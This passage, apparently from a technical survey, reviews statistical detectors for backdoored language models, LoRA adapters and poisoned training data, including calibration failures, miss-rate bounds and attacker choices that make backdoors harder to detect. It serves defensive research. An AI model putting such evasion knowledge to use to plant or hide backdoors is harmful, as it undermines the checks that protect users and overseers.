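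Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test. But the test had only six clean models, so zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

A more extreme case comes from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). LoRA adapters are small sets of weights added to a language model, and their rank determines their size. The paper's statistic separates clean from poisoned adapters perfectly within each rank, but its values differ between ranks. In units of 10⁻⁴, all adapters score 0.78 to 0.86 at rank 8 and 1.25 to 1.34 at rank 32. A threshold of 1.052, set on clean rank-16 adapters, therefore flags every rank-32 adapter and no rank-8 adapter, whether poisoned or not.

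The defender can usually read an adapter's rank from its files and calibrate for it, but a supplier doesn't have to disclose the learning rate. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that a consumer-protection authority supplies the training data and knows the training recipe, so the authority can train comparable reference models.

In principle, a defender could also reverse the test for models by calibrating on backdoored ones. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) already trains clean and backdoored shadow models, though it uses them to train a classifier. The defender chooses the attacks used to create the backdoors, so a bound on the miss rate would cover only similar attacks. The attacker's training settings would also have to match the defender's. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found that the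 learning rate, the number of training passes and the share of poisoned data strongly affect how hard a backdoor is to detect, and an attacker can choose all three.

### Queries, training data and models

*RPP* tests training data without reversing the conformal test. It calibrates on clean examples, so it bounds false alarms. It trains a preliminary model on the suspect dataset, adds noise to each example and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. A small change is suspicious, because a trigger keeps the prediction steady. *RPP* also gives a condition that guarantees detection, but it requires the trigger to be large enough rather than small enough.

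With a 5% target and 100 calibration examples, *RPP* flagged between 5.9% and 29.6% of clean CIFAR-10 examples, depending on how unequal the classes were. The true rate should average about 6% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance does not explain the higher figures. One likely cause is that the preliminary model was trained on the examples being tested but not on the calibration examples. Networks tend to give steadier predictions on examples they were trained on, so clean training examples would look more suspicious than clean calibration examples.

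| What the defender tests | Calibrated on | Error the bound limits | Data needed | How exchangeability fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries (CBD-SCM) | clean inputs | flagging a clean query | a few hundred clean inputs or more | traffic changes |
| Training data (*RPP*) | clean inputs | discarding a clean example | the training set and about 100 clean examples | the model has seen only the inspected examples |
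| Training data (CASCADE) | the 100 most suspicious pairs | keeping a poisoned pair | the training set and pretrained models | the reference pairs are extreme |
| Models (certified detector) | clean shadow models | rejecting a clean model | enough clean images to train the shadow models | suspects come from another recipe |

Model tests take the most computation to calibrate because each reference example is a trained model. On one graphics card, training a shadow model took 31 to 45 seconds for the three smaller datasets and 41 minutes for Tiny ImageNet, so training the 50 used for that dataset took about 34 hours. Most defenders would be unable to train that many large language models.

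A 5% limit on missed queries would stop most attempts to use a backdoor, but the same limit on missed training examples may not stop an attacker from planting one. If an attacker poisons 0.5% of CC3M, or about 16,500 image–caption pairs, a 5% miss rate leaves about 825 of them in the training set. Souly and colleagues were able to backdoor language models with 250 poisoned documents. Image–caption models may need more or fewer poisoned examples, and a bound on the share missed can hold whether or not the attack succeeds.
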